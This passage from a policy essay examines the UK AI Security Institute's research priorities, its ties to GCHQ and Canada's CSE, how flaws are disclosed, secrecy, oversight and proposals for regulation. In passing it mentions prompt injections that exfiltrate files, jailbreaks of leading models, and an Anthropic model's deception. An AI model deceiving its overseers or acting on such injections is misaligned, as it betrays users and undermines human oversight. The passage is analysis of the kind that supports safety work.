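Ministers are a more obvious cause of the formal exclusion, since Kyle announced and defended it. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain was aligning itself with new American priorities. Both countries had refused to sign an international statement on inclusive AI in Paris that same week, and the US institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June. American politics could explain the wording and timing of the British announcement, but it explains AISI's move away from work on bias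 less well, because that move began almost a year before President Trump returned to office.

AI companies may also have influenced AISI's priorities. AISI said in 2024 that it had chosen its first priorities after talking to industry and academics, and it needs the companies' goodwill to get access to unreleased models. Companies have a motive to prefer security tests, because a test of a model's hacking ability gives them free expert help, while a finding of class bias would mostly bring bad publicity. But there is no public evidence that any company asked AISI to drop its work on bias.

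The pace of AI progress probably explains most of the growth in cyber research. All nine of the later cyber posts date from 2026, at least a year after the renaming. That year, models were completing attacks that they had recently been unable to complete. The institute would have had good reason to publish the same results under its old name.

The agencies have some documented influence over research subjects. The 2025 agenda says that AISI works with the NCSC and LASR to identify the cyber attacks that AI might make possible, and this advice could easily affect which tests AISI builds. If the agencies had reshaped the whole programme, one might expect cyber research to have grown most, but in the table, posts on loss of control increased more, and the agencies have much less experience in that area. The explanations can also overlap, since GCHQ could have advised ministers who already wanted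 a change. Drafts of the new remit, with comments from each department, would be much better evidence than a list of publications.

### The Canadian comparison

Canada's institute kept "safety" in its name, has weaker known ties to the country's signals agency, and funds academics through CIFAR. One of CIFAR's two larger projects is about AI that treats speakers of some dialects unfairly, the kind of research that British ministers excluded from AISI's work. This appears to support the view that distance from the security agencies protects a broader range of research topics.

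This is weak evidence that a focus on security narrows research. CIFAR lets academics propose their own topics, and that rule may explain the project better than the institute's name or its distance from CSE does. A fair comparison would also include British research on bias funded by other public bodies, because Canada has given one institute some work that Britain divides among several. The two institutes are also not fully independent, since Canada helps pay for the Alignment Project. Comparing only two countries, which also differ in budget, staff and access to models, cannot isolate the effect of a security focus.

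### Too little on loss of control?

Other critics think AISI's main failing is that it does too little to prevent people from losing control of AI. *Position* (2026) describes the renaming as part of a general retreat from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. It notes that the international AI summits also changed their theme, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. According to the paper, these changes all went in the same direction, although each had its own cause.

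AISI's output is fairly good evidence that it has not retreated from research. Loss of control is the largest specific subject in the table, though three of the 17 posts concern the July incident or experiments that followed it. AISI presented ten papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, on subjects from safeguards to loss of control, according to the AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

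It is harder to say whether the effort is large enough. When the Alignment Project began with £15 million, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post, said the sum "doesn't seem huge". The later total averages £450,000 a project. But the programme has closed to applicants, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar one is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

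Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the strongest reason for more public AI research in 2025, when they wrote in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* that no known technical measure would be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). More tests would not fill that gap, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none.

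The two groups of critics are competing for the same budget, though probably for only a small part of it. The careers experiment needed invented profiles, a language model and some staff time, and AISI already studies the advice that models give. AISI could resume modest tests for bias without taking much from research on control, and the main obstacle is the remit that ministers announced.

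## Secrecy, independence and conflicts of interest

Someone who accepts AISI's choice of subjects may still distrust research done with a signals intelligence agency, because GCHQ and CSE benefit when some software flaws stay unfixed, and they keep much of their work secret. AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### How the agencies decide which flaws to disclose

GCHQ and CSE each have a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The British procedure is called the Equities Process, where an "equity" is a flaw that the agency knows about. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) published it and admitted that they do not disclose every flaw they find.

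The fullest independent description comes from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers. According to its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, officials start by presuming that disclosure is in the national interest. A technical panel and a board then consider the case, and the board can escalate it to an oversight committee. The Canadian framework, which CSE has published, has a similar structure.

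| Stage | UK Equities Process | CSE's Equities Management Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assessment | Experts from across the intelligence agencies | Experts from the Cyber Centre and CSE's signals intelligence and research branches |
| Decision | A board, usually with an NCSC chair; other departments join as required | A board with one chair from the Cyber Centre and one from signals intelligence; the federal police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service are also members |
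| Disagreement | A committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive | The heads of the two branches, then the chief of CSE |
| Review of flaws kept secret | Within 12 months | At least every 12 months |

Suppose CSE found a flaw in a router used by both Canadian hospitals and a hostile government. Its experts would ask how badly an attacker could damage the hospitals, which adversaries could exploit the flaw, and how much skill they would need. They would also ask what intelligence CSE could gain, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could protect the hospitals without telling the manufacturer. If the board could not agree, the case would go to the two branch heads and perhaps to the chief.

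British officials may keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* gives another ground for secrecy, that disclosure could make the product's users less secure. In Britain, the head of the NCSC, the defensive branch, makes the final decision in disputes, while in Canada a chief responsible for both defence and intelligence does. The British arrangement looks better for defenders, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

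Critics object that the agencies decide matters in which they have an interest. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the British decision-makers came almost exclusively from the intelligence community. SecurityWeek pointed out that flaws the Americans share are exempt from the process and that GCHQ has no duty to report publicly on its decisions.

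Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, replied that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make matters worse. The intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, he argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is a good argument for including defenders on the board, but it does not explain why outsiders should be excluded.

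Some evidence suggests that the process works. In 2019 IPCO found that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws. GCHQ also told Microsoft about a serious flaw in its software. Lawfare considered three explanations, the most favourable to GCHQ being that it had found a powerful means of attack and given it up. But GCHQ had not said which was true, and a single disclosure does not show how many flaws the agency has kept secret.

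IPCO was less satisfied that GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of its decisions, which could be high even if each decision looked reasonable. For example, if GCHQ kept 20 flaws secret and an enemy had an independent 5% chance of finding each one within a year, the enemy would have a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

CSE says in its *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet* that its process "favours disclosure" unless there is a very good reason against it. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) began reviewing the framework in September 2023. By July 2025 NSIRA listed the review as "submitted", but its *Communications Security Establishment’s Equities Management Framework* (2025) contains only the letters announcing the review. The Canadian public therefore has no independent findings to compare with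 CSE's assurance.

### Flaws found by AI models, and flaws in them

Neither CSE's framework nor IPCO's descriptions of the British process mention AI, and no public document seems to settle how the rules apply to it. The easiest case is a CSE analyst who uses an AI model to find a flaw in a router. The framework covers flaws that CSE discovers through operational research or obtains in other ways, so it should cover this one too.

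It is less clear how the rules apply to a flaw that a model finds during an AISI test. IPCO's account covers flaws that analysts find at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government" during operational work. AISI is part of government, but testing a model may not count as operational work. Townsend wrote in SecurityWeek that the NCSC says anything reported to it is exempt from the Equities Process and will be disclosed. If AISI reported the flaw to the NCSC as an outsider would, the maker of the flawed product should therefore hear about it. If officials treated the flaw as the government's own discovery, GCHQ might be able to keep it secret. AISI could remove the doubt by publishing a rule that it always tells the maker.

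Canadian researchers have less assurance. CSE's phrase "otherwise obtained" could include flaws that the public reports. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, has criticised CSE and the Cyber Centre for being opaque about how they handle such reports.

Flaws in the models themselves fit the rules less well. CSE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that lets an unauthorised user access a system and affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A prompt injection that made an AI office assistant send private files to a stranger would probably qualify, but a jailbreak might not, because its user may be an ordinary customer who gets a forbidden answer without breaking into anything. On a literal reading, CSE could keep a jailbreak for a popular model without taking it through the framework. The NCSC has encouraged people to report jailbreaks to developers, but that advice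 does not bind GCHQ when its own staff find one.

AI also weakens the case for keeping ordinary flaws secret. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so if a frontier model can find a flaw today, an attacker with a free model may be able to find it before the agency's 12-month review. In the earlier example, if the chance of discovery per flaw rose from 5% to 15%, the combined risk would rise from 64% to 96%. Both agencies would be wise to review AI-discovered flaws more often.

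The United States has a similar conflict, since the National Security Agency both breaks and protects codes. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

### What the public can ask to see

Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ or the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. It does apply to the Cabinet Office, which includes AISI, but section 23 exempts information that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. For current records this exemption is absolute, so officials need not show that disclosure would do harm or weigh the public interest. They can also refuse to say whether the information exists.

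Section 24 covers other information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security. Officials do have to weigh the public interest before withholding this information, as the information regulator explains in ICO's *Section 24*.

If a researcher asked AISI for the NCSC's comments on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, section 23 would probably cover all of them, even a harmless note about a badly labelled diagram. If a private company had made the same comment, AISI would need a different exemption to withhold it and might have to justify using that exemption. Working with GCHQ therefore changes the legal status of part of AISI's research, regardless of how sensitive that part is. Section 23 lets officials withhold such material but does not itself forbid publication, so AISI and the NCSC could still agree to release the harmless comments.

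Canadian law is formally more open, since the Access to Information Act applies to CSE itself and, under the Act's principles, exceptions should be limited and specific. CSE reports to Parliament each year on how it handles requests and posts summaries of those completed in the last two years. It can still withhold information if release could harm defence or international affairs. A stricter exemption protects information that foreign governments supply in confidence, which would cover most reports that reach Canada through Five Eyes channels. CSE also keeps its internal audits private, according to its *Performance results for the internal audit function* (2024).

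Even so, a Canadian can ask both CSE and the industry department for their correspondence about CAISI. A heavily redacted reply would still show that some correspondence exists. These requests would be an easy way to test the undocumented links between the two organisations.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more than the law requires. Besides test results, it has released benchmarks and, since June 2026, parts of the software behind its evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework. Outsiders with access to the same model can use these tools to look for mistakes in AISI's methods.

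AISI also published an account of its own failure in July 2026, a week after discovering it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister Narayan (2026) named AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic when he told Parliament about recent incidents. Silence would have been risky, because people outside AISI had already seen the malicious code. Still, AISI gave far more detail than outsiders could have worked out, and much of it was embarrassing.

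Secrecy is therefore a much stronger criticism of the agencies' contribution than of AISI's own work, most of which readers can judge for themselves.

### Who oversees the agencies

Oversight bodies can see some of what the public cannot. In Britain, the main parliamentary one is the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose remit covers GCHQ's policies, spending, administration and operations, according to the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). This remit is broad enough to include GCHQ's work with AISI and LASR, but the committee's main reports and inquiries from 2023 to 2025 concerned China, international partnerships, Iran and cloud technologies. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action.

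IPCO has inspectors and, since December 2022, a statutory duty to oversee the Equities Process. It received no extra funding for this work, and its 2025–26 budget was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. This suggests that the commissioner is willing to confront ministers, but also that a minister can delay an inspection for months.

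IPCO's inspections now cover AI, but only where it is connected with surveillance powers. An NCSC expert who comments on the design of a simulated network uses no such power, so IPCO would have little reason to examine the advice. The Commons committees that question AISI do not normally see secret material. Only the Intelligence and Security Committee is clearly able to examine GCHQ's influence on AI research, and it has not published an inquiry on the subject.

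The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) answers to NSIRA and to a committee of parliamentarians that reviews national security and intelligence work. CSE says the Intelligence Commissioner also has a quasi-judicial role in overseeing some of its intelligence and cyber security activities. NSIRA has a legal right to any information held by the bodies it reviews, including classified and privileged material, except cabinet confidences. It could therefore find out whether CSE had influenced a project at the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). But an investigation can finish without the public learning its result, as the equities review shows.

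### Access by consent

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent models before release from developers including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Supporters of AISI's security ties can argue that those ties make this access possible. AISI can offer a company security-cleared staff, the NCSC's help with security, and a legal basis for keeping some results secret. On this view, the secrecy that critics dislike helps persuade developers to cooperate.

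CAISI, which has weaker security ties, reports no access of this kind, but its lack of a large testing team could also explain that.

In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked the laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI's links with GCHQ, one of America's closest intelligence partners, did not prevent the interruption. Being part of CSE had also not protected the Cyber Centre's access to Anthropic's Mythos model earlier that year. Security credentials probably help to win a company's trust, but they give little protection against a decision by the American government. They may have helped to shorten AISI's interruption, though outsiders would find that hard to establish.

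Critics of the arrangement think that a body with no power to demand a model or block its release cannot act as a check. A developer can refuse access, allow too little time for testing, or release the model despite the findings. Dependence could also make AISI cautious about embarrassing a company whose next model it wants to test. Its publications show little sign of that, and include jailbreaks of leading models and a detailed account of deception by an Anthropic model, but AISI chose which findings to publish.

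The risk of inaction is better documented. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra when AISI announced the Zero Energy result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks are acceptable.

Personal ties to developers can cause conflicts too. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the public agency for ambitious research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what prevented commercially valuable information from being shared. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop research programmes with ARIA, which would make her question relevant to AISI.

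### Is AISI fit for its purpose?

By October 2026, ministers were under pressure to decide whether to give AISI powers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan had told MPs in September that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" open. On 12 October he went further and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not announce a law giving AISI powers.

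In the same speech, he cited the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, to argue that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. The comparison also supports his critics, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no right to see a model.

The next day, MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned AISI and senior officials last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Ten days later, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with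 American and Chinese developments, but thought it was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

AISI seems well suited to the purpose ministers gave it in 2023. Its critics want someone to enforce safety, which has never been AISI's job, but they disagree about who should do it.

The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator, and says the government has already promised to make it a statutory body. Even if it has, Parliament could give AISI legal status and secure funding without any power over developers, so that promise would fall well short of the group's proposal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator that covers the whole supply chain and has enforcement powers.

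The business committee doubts that any single measure would be enough. In November it proposed combining targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It accepts that a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed but notes that safety standards are still immature. It discusses giving ministers interim powers as one option.

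Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose reducing AISI's reliance on early access to models. They want AISI to help set requirements for British companies that test AI, and the national accreditation service could then certify those companies. This would make AISI useful even when a developer refused to give it access to a model. It would help less with the most dangerous unreleased models, because private testers would also need permission to examine them.

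There is a good case for keeping testing and enforcement apart. Developers may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them, and AISI would have less reason to defend a decision if another body had made it. Parliament could let a regulator demand access and delay a release in Britain, and require it to consider AISI's evidence. Such a law could stop a company from selling an untested model to British customers, but it could not overcome an American ban and would do little about an open-weight model that anyone can download from abroad.

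### Evidence that would settle the objections

| Objection | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Document or test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agencies may keep flaws that AI research uncovers | They exploit flaws, and the published rules do not mention AI | Both processes favour disclosure, and IPCO found careful decisions in 2019 | A public rule for flaws found by or in AI models, with yearly counts of those disclosed and kept |
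| Secrecy stops outsiders from checking the research | Section 23 exempts GCHQ's contributions, even in AISI's files | AISI publishes results, tools and an account of its own failure | The NCSC's comments on Zero Energy, and a repeat of the test on the network as it was before the NCSC's review |
| AISI cannot act as a check on developers | It cannot compel access or block a release, and it lost access for 17 days | It tests leading models before release and publishes unwelcome findings | A record of every access request, and of every release that a developer changed or delayed because of AISI's findings |
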